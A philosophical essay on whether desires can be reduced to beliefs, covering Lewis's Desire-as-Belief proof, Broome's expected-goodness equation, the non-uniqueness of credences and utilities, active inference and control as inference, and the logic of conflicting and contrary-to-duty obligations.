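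Lewis accepted that a view of this kind was consistent. He argued that Price's equation reduced to one he called Desire by Necessity: V(*A*) = C(*G* | *A*), where *G* is the proposition that something objectively good happens. If every rational agent measures outcomes against the same *G*, any two with the same beliefs must want the same things. Lewis called this "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough", but not the right form, because he was looking for one that allowed well-informed, rational people to want different things.

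Campbell suggests that Price could answer by letting *G* vary. One person's *G* might be that people are comfortable, and another's that people keep their promises. Each person's desires would then depend on his beliefs, but the two might agree about every fact and still want different things. If they share all their beliefs, some other difference must explain why one measures outcomes by comfort and the other by promises. A Humean would say they have different basic desires.

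Campbell also claims that Lewis's proof is unsound. Let *H* be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good for a good state of affairs to obtain, so a rational agent has credence 1 in *H*°. By the thesis, V(*H*) = 1, and by similar reasoning V(not-*H*) = 0. Averaging over *H* and not-*H* then gives V(*A*) = C(*H* | *A*), so the thesis implies

C(*A*°) = C(*H* | *A*)

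If this is right, a credence in *A*° is already conditional on *A*, so learning *A* can't change it, and *A* and *A*° are always independent. Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question by treating *A* and *A*° as separate propositions whose probabilities can vary as they do in the table.

The derivation probably helps Lewis more than it hurts him. If *A*° is an ordinary proposition, the credences in the table are permissible and the update does destroy independence, so a thesis that implies this can't happen is false. Campbell could reply that *A*° is a special proposition whose probability always equals a conditional probability. But Lewis published a proof in 1976 that there are no such propositions, apart from trivial cases. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could appeal to this result, but says that this would be a different argument against the thesis and that the result is controversial.

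### Desire as expected goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson have an objection to the original thesis that doesn't depend on Lewis's proof. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and are about to drown. Suppose our credence is 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving both would be good. According to the thesis, saving both is only slightly more desirable than saving Ann. Most of us would think it about twice as desirable, but a credence can't be twice 0.9. The thesis goes wrong here because it doesn't account for degrees of goodness.

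Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that he expects good from it. If *G*ᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*, then

V(*A*) = Σ *i* × C(*G*ᵢ | *A*)

Suppose the porter thinks that if Box 7 leaves, there is a 0.5 probability that things will be good to degree 10, a 0.3 probability to degree 5, and a 0.2 probability to degree 0. The desirability of its leaving is then 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5. Saving Ann and Bob causes no difficulty, because we can expect the world to be much better with both of them alive.

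Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's formula if the utility of each complete world is its degree of goodness. Jeffrey's formula averages the utilities of the worlds in which *A* is true, and Broome's groups those worlds by how good they are and averages over the groups. Broome's equation is therefore consistent with decision theory, and Broome thought that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. They would disagree about whether people's desires are what ultimately makes a world good, as Humeans believe.

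The equation leaves out beliefs that particular acts are good. Williams points out that on Broome's view the value judgements that have to motivate people are about complete outcomes, whereas it is natural to ask how a person could be motivated by the belief that giving this money to charity would be good. Broome can say that the person expects the world to be better if he gives the money away, but not that this expectation is a degree of belief in the proposition "Giving the money away is good".

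### Causal decision theory and less ideal agents

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, strengthened Lewis's result but found ways for an anti-Humean to escape it. One is to adopt causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause, not by what it is evidence for.

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which these differ. An open box contains a thousand dollars. A closed box contains a million if a reliable predictor predicted that you would take only the closed box, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. Suppose you think it equally likely that the million is there or not. Taking both boxes can't change what is in them, so a causal decision theorist values it at 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. If you then learn that you are going to take both, you will conclude that the closed box is almost certainly empty,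 and the value falls to little more than 1,000. Learning *A*, that you will take both boxes, has changed the value of *A*, so line 2 of the proof fails.

Williams shows that a version of Lewis's proof still works for some agents on two common formulations of causal decision theory. It applies to an agent who already knows the relevant chances, or knows which outcomes depend on his acts, because for him the probability of an outcome if he *were* to do *A* is just its ordinary probability given *A*.

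A third formulation avoids the problem. It uses the probabilities of statements such as "If I did *A*, the result would be good", and *A*° can be a statement of this form. Williams objects that following it leads to bad decisions. On some theories of such statements, you can be certain that if you tossed a fair coin many times, it would not land heads every time, although there is a tiny chance that it would. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets instead of one if you agree to toss the coin, but will send you to hell if it lands heads every time. On this formulation, hell gets no weight, so you should accept the offer. An anti-Humean who adopts the formulation to save the thesis has to accept decisions like this or find a different theory of "if" statements.

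Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the proof applies only to extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory can't express what anti-Humeans believe. The porter certainly doesn't conditionalise on everything he hears. But ordinary people violate the equation, which is why Weintraub read it as a claim about rational agents. If it also fails for ideally rational agents, its defender has to describe some intermediate kind of agent for whom it holds. The second suggestion is safer, but if it is right, we can't use decision theory to work out how strongly someone with a given belief about the good should want something.

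### Letting the meaning of "good" change

In the proof, *A*° is the same proposition before and after the porter learns something. Hájek and Pettit point out that it needn't be if goodness depends partly on the state of the person judging. Suppose "It would be good for Box 7 to leave" means "I approve of Box 7 leaving." The sentence may express a different proposition when the porter's attitudes change. After he learns that at least one of the two propositions is true, his credence in the old *A*° is 2/3, but his credence in the new *A*° might be 1/2, which would still match his desire.

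To avoid Lewis's proof, the proposition that something is good has to change as a person's credences or desires change. Letting "good" mean different things to different people isn't enough, because the proof is about one person who changes his mind.

Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy. However much the porter desires something, we can usually find some proposition that he believes to the same degree, but we need a reason to think it is the proposition that the thing is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established ethical theories give such a reason. Some consequentialists, for example, think the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own credences. On this view, what "right" applies to changes with those credences.

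These theories remove the obstacle Lewis found, but they don't show that the equation is true. A porter who is certain that he mildly approves of moving the box has a credence of 1 that he approves of it, but only a mild desire to move it. And if "good" just means "I approve of it", his belief that the move is good is about an attitude he already has, so the attitude can hardly consist in that belief.

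Hájek and Pettit discuss a different drawback. If the foreman says that moving the box is good and the porter denies it, each is reporting his own attitude, and they don't seem to disagree about any fact. Hájek and Pettit reply that people may assume they are similar enough that a difference in attitude suggests one of them has made a mistake. This assumption gives the foreman and the porter a reason to keep talking, which is most of what we need from a disagreement, but both statements may still be true.

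Bradley and Stefánsson reach a similar view of goodness by denying line 2. On Jeffrey's usual scale, zero is the value of learning nothing new, so desirability measures how much better or worse a piece of news is than what the person already expected. Learning *A* can therefore change the desirability of *A*. Suppose the porter values having Box 7 out of the store room at 10 and having it in at 0, and has credence 0.5 in each. He expects 5, so the news that it is out has desirability 10 − 5 = 5. When his credence that it is out rises to 0.9, he expects 9, and the news has desirability 1. Once he is certain, it has desirability 0.

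Williams's version of the proof keeps the utilities of complete worlds fixed at 10 and 0, which makes line 2 correct. So the dispute is partly about which quantity we should call desire. We ordinarily use the word for both. Someone who has recovered from an illness has stopped longing to be well, but still prefers being well to being ill.

Denying line 2 doesn't rescue the original thesis if "good" has a fixed meaning. Everything a person is certain of would be equally desirable, so he would have to be equally confident that each was good. If the porter knew that one colleague had been rescued and another crushed, he would have to be as confident that the crushing was good as he was that the rescue was good.

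Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's formula, but it seems to have the opposite problem. Learning *A* doesn't change any credence conditional on *A*, so the equation seems to imply that the desirability of *A* never changes when we learn it. A draft of Bradley and Stefánsson's paper, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), gives a detailed solution in which "the world is good to degree 5" stands for whichever worlds have desirability 5 for the person at the time. Worlds in which Box 7 is out belonged to that group when the porter's credence was 0.5, and they move to the group for degree 0 once he is certain. The numbers attached to the worlds have changed, but his ranking of them hasn't. On this reading, Broome's equation is consistent with both conditionalisation and Jeffrey's scale, as is a version of Lewis's thesis that allows for degrees of goodness.

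But a person's desirabilities now determine which worlds count as good to degree 5, so the equation holds whether his beliefs about the good produce his desires or the other way round. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this and think both Humeans and anti-Humeans could endorse it.

### What the proof excludes

Lewis proved that there can't be a fixed proposition for each *A* whose credence always equals the desirability of *A*, if a rational agent may conditionalise on any evidence and learning *A* doesn't change how desirable *A* is. The proof doesn't exclude a rule, such as Broome's equation, for working out what a rational agent wants from its beliefs about how good the possible outcomes are. An agent that followed Broome's equation could store only beliefs, some of them about goodness, and calculate how desirable each option was when it had to choose.

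It doesn't follow that the agent's desires consist in those beliefs. Suppose the porter stops believing that a clear store room is at all good but still wants it clear. He no longer satisfies Broome's equation, and he could satisfy it again by changing either his belief or his desire. An anti-Humean using the equation would say that he should give up the desire because the belief was his only ground for it, while a Humean using the same equation could say that he was wrong about what he valued.

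## Whether goals can be stored as probabilities

An agent that follows Broome's equation stores credences about how good things are, and its designer can tell which numbers concern goodness and which concern boxes. Someone who knew only the agent's preferences would have to infer which numbers were beliefs and which were goals, and in Jeffrey's decision theory the preferences often aren't enough to determine this. Some designers have also written an agent's goals as probabilities from the start.

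### Two porters with the same preferences

Suppose one porter has credence 0.5 that the store room will be clear at six o'clock, and values a clear room at 1 and a cluttered one at −1. A second porter has credence 0.75 and values the two outcomes at 2/3 and −2. The second porter is more confident, but success matters less to him and failure matters more. Both rank a clear room first, a room that is either clear or cluttered second (with desirability 0), and a cluttered room last.

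It is easy to make two people agree about three propositions, but the method behind the example works for any number of them. Let Q(*A*) be the credence of *A* times its desirability, P(*A*) × V(*A*). To get the second porter from the first, we leave Q alone and change the credences:

P′(*A*) = P(*A*) + Q(*A*)/2

The new desirability is Q(*A*) divided by the new credence, which works out as

V′(*A*) = V(*A*) / (1 + V(*A*)/2)

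As long as every desirability is above −2, V′ rises whenever V rises, so the order of the propositions stays the same.

Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* gives an example that involves choices, with two paths and two possible worlds. In a porter's version, Box 7 is either upstairs or in the yard, and the porter can look in only one place. Finding the box matters more if it is upstairs. The porter also has credences about where he will look, and at first he thinks all four combinations of where the box is and where he looks are equally likely.

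| Case | Credence | Value | New credence | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box is upstairs and he looks there | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| The box is upstairs and he looks in the yard | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| The box is in the yard and he looks there | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| The box is in the yard and he looks upstairs | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |

With the old numbers, looking upstairs has desirability 0.25 and looking in the yard has −0.25. With the new numbers, the desirabilities are about 0.22 and −0.29, so he looks upstairs either way.

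However, where he looks is independent of where the box is only in the old set of numbers. In the new set, his credence that the box is upstairs is 2/3 given that he looks upstairs and 2/7 given that he looks in the yard, as if his choice were evidence about the box's location.

New evidence won't show which numbers are his. If we conditionalise both sets of credences on the same evidence and keep the values of the four cases fixed, he should still do the same thing under either set.

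Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gave theorems on when a preference ranking fits some pair of credences and desirabilities, and on how many pairs it fits. In general, if P and V fit a ranking, so do

P′(*A*) = P(*A*) × (*c*V(*A*) + *d*) and V′(*A*) = (*a*V(*A*) + *b*) / (*c*V(*A*) + *d*)

provided that *ad* − *bc* is positive and the new credences are positive and add up to 1. In the example *a* and *d* are 1, *b* is 0 and *c* is 1/2.

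When *c* is 0, the credences stay the same and only the scale of desirability changes, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, suggests separating a person's values from his beliefs by looking only at the desirability of complete possible worlds. This works once we know his credences. But when *c* isn't 0, the values of the worlds change along with the credences, and we can't tell from his preferences which set of values is his.

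### Goals as a second probability function

Vladimir Nesov had made a similar observation in the 2009 post *Bayesian utility*. The post rescales an agent's utilities so that their average is 1, then multiplies each possibility's utility by the agent's credence in it. If the utilities are all positive, the products form a second set of probabilities. The desirability of a proposition is then its probability in this second set divided by the agent's credence in it, and the agent can update both sets by conditionalising.

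We can add 2 to each of the first porter's values and halve the result, which turns 1 and −1 into 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these by his credences of 0.5 gives 0.75 and 0.25, which are the second porter's credences. The same pair of numbers can therefore encode one porter's goals and another's beliefs.

So goals can be stored as probabilities, at least when utilities have a lower limit. But the agent still has to keep track of which set of probabilities represents goals and which represents beliefs, even though both have the same format. The porter prefers a clear room because its ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, while a cluttered room's is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If he mixed up the two sets, he would invert the ratios, get 0.67 and 2, and prefer the cluttered room.

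### Demski's reading and its critics

Demski, following an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, draws each proposition as an arrow, with its probability on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical. A proposition's desirability is the slope of its arrow. If two propositions exclude each other, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. Preference depends only on which arrows lie clockwise of which, and we can stretch or rotate the whole picture, within limits, without changing that order. Demski concludes that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation", and is drawn to the view that a probability measures how much an agent cares about what happens in a given world.

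Several readers of Demski's post objected. One pointed out that if a person thinks the state of the world is independent of his action, his credences must satisfy a constraint that the rotated numbers violate. Demski agrees that the new correlation is weird, but regards it as a surprising fact about Jeffrey's theory and thinks it is cheating to adopt axioms that rule it out. I think the objection is a good one for someone who already accepts causal decision theory. He cares whether looking upstairs could affect where the box is, and the two sets of numbers differ on whether the box's location is correlated with his looking.

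Another reader asked why we should call either number a probability if we start with only a preference ranking. A third preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the laws of probability from conditions on coherent belief before he considered choice. These objections don't dispute the mathematics. They suggest that a ranking of propositions contains less information than the mind that produced it, so our inability to separate belief from desire in the ranking is no reason to think the porter has only one state. In his dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), Richard Bradley interprets the result more modestly, as showing that behaviour underdetermines the beliefs and desires we attribute to people.

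Demski also admits that the framework requires an agent to have preferences between any two events, including ones it can't influence, which may be absurd. This strengthens the result in one respect, because someone who sees only an agent's actions has much less information than a complete ranking would provide.

### What would make the numbers unique

One way to get unique credences is to assume that desirability has no upper or lower limit. With *c* at 1/2, any proposition with a desirability below −2 would get a negative credence, which is impossible. A smaller positive *c* allows worse prospects but still sets a limit, and a negative *c* limits how good prospects can be. If desirability is unlimited in both directions, *c* must be 0, and the credences can't change. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, describes the same two possibilities geometrically. Either the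 credences are unique and desirability is fixed up to a change of scale, or the transformations with a nonzero *c* are available.

The porter's credence that the store room will be clear would be a definite number only if he also thought that, for any limit we might name, something could be better than it and something else worse. It is strange for his beliefs about a store room to depend on this.

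We could instead ask the porter which propositions he finds more probable, and treat his answers as basic rather than derive them from his preferences. One answer is enough if he finds two propositions equally probable but not equally desirable, because any transformation with a nonzero *c* would give the two propositions different credences. The first porter thinks the room is as likely to be clear as cluttered, so the second porter's numbers can't be his. This remedy is much more natural, but it assumes from the start that being more confident of one thing than another is a different attitude from preferring it.

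Bradley uses only preferences, but his agents also rank conditionals, such as "If the lift is working, Box 7 will be down by noon", according to which they would rather have true. He proves that if this larger ranking meets suitable conditions, the credences are unique and the desirabilities are unique except for their scale.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory is one possible way to avoid the problem. In it, an agent ranks acts, and each act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The theory yields a single set of credences only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that no choice could test this assumption, and that without it infinitely many sets of credences fit the same preferences.

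One of Demski's readers mentions a familiar case of this kind from finance. Suppose an investor has credence 0.1 that the market will crash, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her in a crash, when she will be poor. For small bets, she behaves exactly like someone who values dollars equally in both states but has credence 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, that the market will crash. Traders use adjusted probabilities like these to price options. But the investor's actual credence in a crash is still 0.1, as we could find out by asking her.

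### Inferring goals from an agent that makes mistakes

All these theories assume the agent is rational. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

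Suppose we watch a porter carry boxes out of the store room all day. He may want the room clear and be good at getting what he wants. He may want the room full but always do what serves his aims worst. Or he may want nothing and carry boxes out by reflex. Each of these combinations of planner and reward predicts what we saw and the same behaviour tomorrow, so watching him longer won't tell us which is right.

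Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't work out what the porter wants by choosing the simplest theory that fits his behaviour, as scientists usually do when theories fit the data equally well. If we already have a description of his behaviour, it takes only a few more words to add "and he wants nothing" or "and whatever he does is what he wants". The explanation we would actually accept includes both what he wants and where he goes wrong, for instance that he wants the room clear but forgets the top shelf. This contains more information than the behaviour alone, so it is likely to be more complex than the other two. To reach it, the observer needs assumptions that the behaviour doesn't supply about what counts as a mistake, such as that people who look annoyed after an action probably regret it.

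Like Bradley's result, this conclusion is about an observer's evidence. There may still be a fact about what the porter wants, which someone who could inspect his brain might discover. But the conclusion means that a machine trained to copy behaviour need not have acquired the goals its designers attribute to it.

### Active inference

In active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of perception and action, an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and acts to avoid surprise. It has no separate reward function. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* that the agent's model can include an optimism bias, which makes the sensations the agent prefers count as more likely. A porter that worked this way would want a clear store room by, in a sense, expecting to see one, and would move the boxes to avoid the surprise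 of seeing clutter.

This looks like a theory on which goals are beliefs. It looks less like one when we see how the agent chooses between plans. It scores each plan π by its *expected free energy*, and lower scores are better:

G(π) = D[Q(*o* | π) ‖ P\*(*o*)] + E[H(P(*o* | *s*))]

Here *o* is what the agent will observe and *s* is the hidden state. Q(*o* | π) is the distribution of observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and P\*(*o*) is the distribution it prefers. The first term, *risk*, measures how far the predicted distribution is from the preferred one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which averages ln(Q/P\*) with the weights Q. The second term, *ambiguity*, is the average uncertainty (entropy, H) about what the agent would observe even if it knew the hidden state. It is high for a plan that leads into a dark room, where a porter can't tell a clear floor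 from a cluttered one. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) mostly defines risk over states instead of observations, and includes further terms that reward an agent for improving its model.

Suppose the lights are on, so that ambiguity is zero, and the porter is comparing three plans. The table gives each plan's risk for two strengths of preference.

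| Plan | Predicted probability of a clear room | Risk if P\*(clear) = 0.9 | Risk if P\*(clear) = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the boxes with a colleague | 1 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Move the boxes alone | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1.76 | 5.89 |

The porter never chooses to do nothing, because the outcome he predicts from it is so far from the one he prefers. But in the column for 0.9, the plan that might fail scores better than the plan that is certain to work. This is because the score, risk plus ambiguity, equals the average of −ln P\*(*o*) minus the information the porter expects to gain about the hidden state. He learns nothing from a plan that is sure to succeed, and when his preference is weak, the missing information outweighs the gain in reliability. If the designer wants him to care most about clearing the room, she has to put nearly all the preferred probability on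 the room being clear, as in the last column.

The interest in information is useful in other cases. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe a maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The agent can't leave whichever side it enters, but a cue shows where the cheese is. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't foresee that the cue will lead it to the cheese. It still visits the cue first because the cue resolves one bit of uncertainty.

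The formula contains two distributions over the same observations. As Torresan and colleagues describe it, the predicted distribution reflects the agent's current beliefs about where a plan will lead, and it changes as the agent learns. The preferred distribution is the same for every plan, and the designer usually has to specify it in advance. If the porter replaced P\* with Q, every plan would have zero risk, and he would have no reason to prefer clearing the room to leaving it cluttered. If a porter in a cluttered warehouse gradually adjusted P\* towards what he usually saw, he would come to want clutter.

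P\* doesn't change when the porter sees a cluttered room. He changes the room to match P\*, as Anscombe's shopper buys what is on his list. A defender of the single-state view could still call P\* a belief, since it is a probability distribution and belongs to the agent's model. Wilson and colleagues accept that P\* guides action in this way, and say that active inference preserves the classical division between belief and desire. Its belief-like states are the agent's updated probabilities for hidden states, and its desire-like states are log-probabilities over observations. An agent can therefore represent that it is in one situation while wanting to observe something else.

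Torresan and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the preferred distribution. Their simulated agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, without knowing at first what their moves would do. Some had "hard" preferences, which put almost all the probability on one square, and others had "soft" preferences, which spread it over several. Some of each also had a series of intermediate goals. Each of the four groups had ten agents, and each agent made 200 attempts.

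All the agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals reached the corner on every attempt from the eighth onwards. The agents without intermediate goals were less reliable, but they found all six shortest routes and learned more about how the grid worked. The designers can set the goals independently of the beliefs, but the goals affect which beliefs the agent later acquires, because they determine where it goes and what it sees. The grid is tiny and every agent could see its own position, so the experiment is better as an illustration of this than as evidence about how large systems behave.

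### Control as inference

A different design shows what can go wrong when information about goals is allowed to change an agent's predictions. In *control as inference*, the designer adds an artificial event to the agent's model, which we can call success. The probability of success is proportional to e raised to the power of the reward, so it is high when the reward is high. The agent then supposes that it will succeed, and uses the ordinary rules of probability to infer what it must have done. If it had no initial leaning towards any action, the probability it gives to each is proportional to

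E[e^reward | action]

When every action has a known outcome, this works well, and better actions get more weight. But suppose the porter can take a safe job with a reward of 1 or a gamble that gives a reward of 2 or −10 with equal probability. The safe job scores e¹, or about 2.7. The gamble scores half of e² plus half of e⁻¹⁰, or about 3.7, so the porter will choose it about 58 per cent of the time, even though its expected reward is −4.

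He goes wrong because he has treated success as evidence about the gamble as well as about his action. Given that he gambled and succeeded, the gamble almost certainly paid off, so his credence that he would lose falls from 0.5 to about 6 in a million, although the odds haven't changed. The second of the two porters with the same preferences also had inflated credence in the good outcome, but his values had changed to compensate, so his choices stayed the same. Here the rewards haven't changed to offset the shift in credences.

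The standard repair is the one that Sergey Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Instead of letting the supposition of success revise the whole model, the designer holds fixed the probabilities that describe how the world responds to each action. The agent may revise only its probabilities for its own actions. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and in a one-step problem the weight of each action becomes

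e^(E[reward | action])

With the expectation now inside the exponent, the safe job still scores about 2.7, but the gamble scores e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, so the porter chooses the gamble less than 1 per cent of the time. The repaired agent still uses only probabilities, but its designer has had to specify which of them the goal may change and which only evidence may change.

An agent with a utility of e^reward, who knew that the gamble was even, would score the safe job at 2.7 and the gamble at 3.7. The unrepaired porter gives the same scores, so one could argue that he isn't deluded and just loves risk, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching them choose. The designer can tell which he is because she knows what the rewards were supposed to measure, and she can look inside the model and find that its probability of losing an even gamble is 6 in a million.

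## Whether directives are revised in the way beliefs are

If the same rules work for revising an agent's goals and its beliefs, a designer has one less reason to represent them separately. The rules seem to differ most when two directives conflict, and when the agent has already failed to carry one out.

### Bernard Williams on conflicting obligations

Suppose a porter believes that Box 7 and Box 8 are both in the van, and then learns that the van holds only one box. At least one of his beliefs is false, so he has reason to doubt each of them. He has also promised the foreman to stay until the store room is clear, and his daughter to be home by seven. When the lift breaks down, he realises he can't do both. This gives him no reason to doubt that he made either promise, or that he ought to keep it.

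Bernard Williams drew this contrast in *Ethical consistency*, a 1965 essay comparing conflicts of obligation with conflicts of belief and of desire. As Foot summarises it, one of two irreconcilable beliefs has to give way, but an obligation that gives way to another leaves a "remainder". If the porter stays at work, he may regret letting his daughter down, and he owes her an explanation. If he decides that Box 8 isn't in the van, he may wonder why he thought it was, but giving up that belief doesn't leave him with an obligation.

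People sometimes live with inconsistent beliefs, as Harman pointed out, but they know they must eventually give up at least one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams argued in another paper that rationality requires us to see conflicts of belief as ultimately removable, but doesn't require us to see ethical conflicts that way.

If both of the porter's obligations are real, they seem to lead to a contradiction:

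1. He ought to stay until the room is clear.
2. He ought to be home by seven.
3. He can't do both.
4. So he ought to do both. (From lines 1 and 2.)
5. But it isn't true that he ought to do both. (From line 3, because "ought" implies "can".)

Williams rejected the step to line 4, which philosophers call agglomeration. The porter thinks he ought to do *each* of the two things, but he doesn't think he ought to do *both*.

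Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, accepts Williams's description of moral conflict but thinks dropping agglomeration altogether goes too far. In an example from John Horty, the law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. We want to conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, which requires combining the two obligations. Beirlaen therefore allows us to combine obligations only when it is possible to satisfy them together.

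This rule still gives odd results if we also accept the step in Ross's paradox from "He ought to stay" to "He ought to stay or sing." The porter can satisfy this new obligation and still be home by seven, so the rule lets us combine it with his obligation to be home by seven. But he can't stay and be home by seven, so he can satisfy both obligations only by singing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives a second argument, which doesn't use agglomeration. The porter ought to stay at work, and staying rules out being home by seven. If people ought to do whatever their duties necessarily involve, he ought not to be home by seven, although he also ought to be. The usual response is to reject that principle. Since it also produces Ross's paradox and the obligation to sing, I think it is the one to restrict, though Smith's inference needs some version of it.

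### Whether such conflicts are only apparent

Many philosophers, including Kant and Mill, assumed that a good moral theory would leave no real conflicts between moral demands. *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason* (Fives, 2024) describes the view that Williams opposed, on which the stronger demand cancels the weaker one, so the conflict was never real. If the demands are equally strong, defenders of this view can say that the duty is to satisfy either one. For example, few people think that someone who can save only one of two drowning swimmers must do wrong whichever she saves.

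Williams's side appeals to how people feel afterwards. Cholbi (2016) sets out the argument in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*. It is rational for the agent to reproach herself whichever of the two things she does. Self-reproach is rational only if she has acted wrongly, so she acts wrongly whatever she does.

The second premise is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will deeply regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. One could reply that the porter should feel remorse rather than regret, but remorse involves believing that one did wrong, so the reply assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Cholbi suggests instead that when we deliberate we assume every conflict has a solution, and a hard case makes us fear that we have fallen short of that ideal.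 This might account for an uneasy conscience, but it doesn't explain why the porter should apologise to his daughter in particular.

Fives asks why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. The best answer is probably that a reason can be outweighed without being cancelled. Encyclopedia.com's *Moral Dilemmas* compares a weaker moral requirement to a physical force, which can still have some effect against a stronger one. If the porter's daughter rings to say that she is staying with a friend, her father owes her nothing for staying late. If she is waiting at home, he should at least ring her, even if everyone agrees that he was right to stay. So a directive can still make a difference after the agent has rightly decided not to follow it, whether or not we call this a real dilemma.

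Foot makes a more general objection to what Williams concluded from such cases. A person can correctly judge that he has two social engagements for the same evening, and we don't take this as a reason to deny that such judgements describe facts. In the same way, the porter can correctly believe both that he owes it to the foreman to stay and that he owes it to his daughter to go home. Williams's contrast is therefore between beliefs and obligations, and it doesn't prove that beliefs about obligations are a special kind of belief.

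### Fulfilled, cancelled or outranked

Orders show the same contrast more simply. The porter might believe that Box 7 is out of the store room, or might have an order to get it out.

| What he learns | The belief | The order |
|---|---|---|
| The box is out | He keeps it | He has fulfilled it and can forget it |
| The box is still in | He gives it up | He keeps it and moves the box |
| The person he got it from takes it back | He looks for other evidence | The order is cancelled |
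| Someone more senior contradicts it | He asks which of them is better informed | The senior order outranks it |

In the first two rows, directives and beliefs are almost opposites, as we would expect from direction of fit. A standing order, such as the fire rule, is an exception to the first row because the porter never finishes with it. In the last two rows, directives and beliefs differ less. If the manager withdraws an order that outranked the foreman's, the porter should follow the foreman's order again. Beliefs can also come back. A porter may stop believing that Box 7 is upstairs because a colleague says she saw it in the van. If she then admits that she misread the label, the porter will again believe that the box is upstairs.

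A manager's order overrides a foreman's even if she knows no more than the foreman does, whereas seniority matters to belief only so far as senior people are better informed.

### Chisholm's four sentences

An order can also have consequences after someone has violated it. A promise-breaker should apologise, and a porter who leaves a box on the stairs should at least put up a warning sign. Philosophers call these *contrary-to-duty* obligations. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that they cause trouble for deontic logic, using four sentences:

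1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In standard deontic logic, "It ought to be that *A*" is true if *A* holds in every ideal world, roughly every world in which people do everything they ought to. If *g* is "Jones goes" and *t* is "Jones tells them", the natural translation is O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t* and ¬*g*.

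The first two lines imply that Jones goes in every ideal world and tells his neighbours in every ideal world where he goes, so he ought to tell them (O*t*). The last two lines imply that he ought not to tell them (O¬*t*). He would then both tell them and not tell them in every ideal world. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) explains that such a pair of obligations leaves no ideal worlds, but the standard logic assumes that there is at least one.

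We could avoid the contradiction by translating lines 2 and 3 in the same form, but then one of Chisholm's sentences would be redundant. If we translate line 3 as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), to match line 2, it follows from line 1, because Jones goes in every ideal world and any sentence that begins "if he doesn't go" is trivially true there. "It ought to be that if he doesn't go, he burns their house down" would follow too. If we instead translate line 2 as *g* → O*t*, to match line 3, it follows from line 4, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false.

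The puzzle depends on a difference between beliefs and directives. Without the "oughts", line 1 would predict that Jones will go. Line 4 would refute it, and anyone who learned that he isn't going would drop the prediction and keep the other lines. With the "oughts", line 4 means only that Jones has violated line 1, and we want to keep all four lines.

It doesn't follow that the first three lines have no truth values. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) proposes keeping a single "ought" and using a stronger "if", one that isn't true merely because its first half is false. With this conditional in lines 2 and 3, we can infer only that Jones ought not to tell his neighbours. The paper concludes that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from here, not on a perfect one. Thomason thinks nobody has found a definitive solution because the puzzle combines several problems. One is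 that an unconditional "ought" depends on context. For example, "Jones ought to go" may be sensible advice in the morning but not after the last train has left.

### Input/output logic

David Makinson, who had complained in 1998 about how deontic logicians ignored norm-propositions, worked out a different approach with Leendert van der Torre. In the input/output logic they published in 2000, a norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), where *a* is a condition and *x* is what the norm requires when the condition holds. The pair isn't a sentence, so it is neither true nor false. Facts go in, and requirements come out. If *G* is the set of norms and *A* the set of facts, the basic definition is

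out(*G*, *A*) = Cn(*G*(Cn(*A*)))

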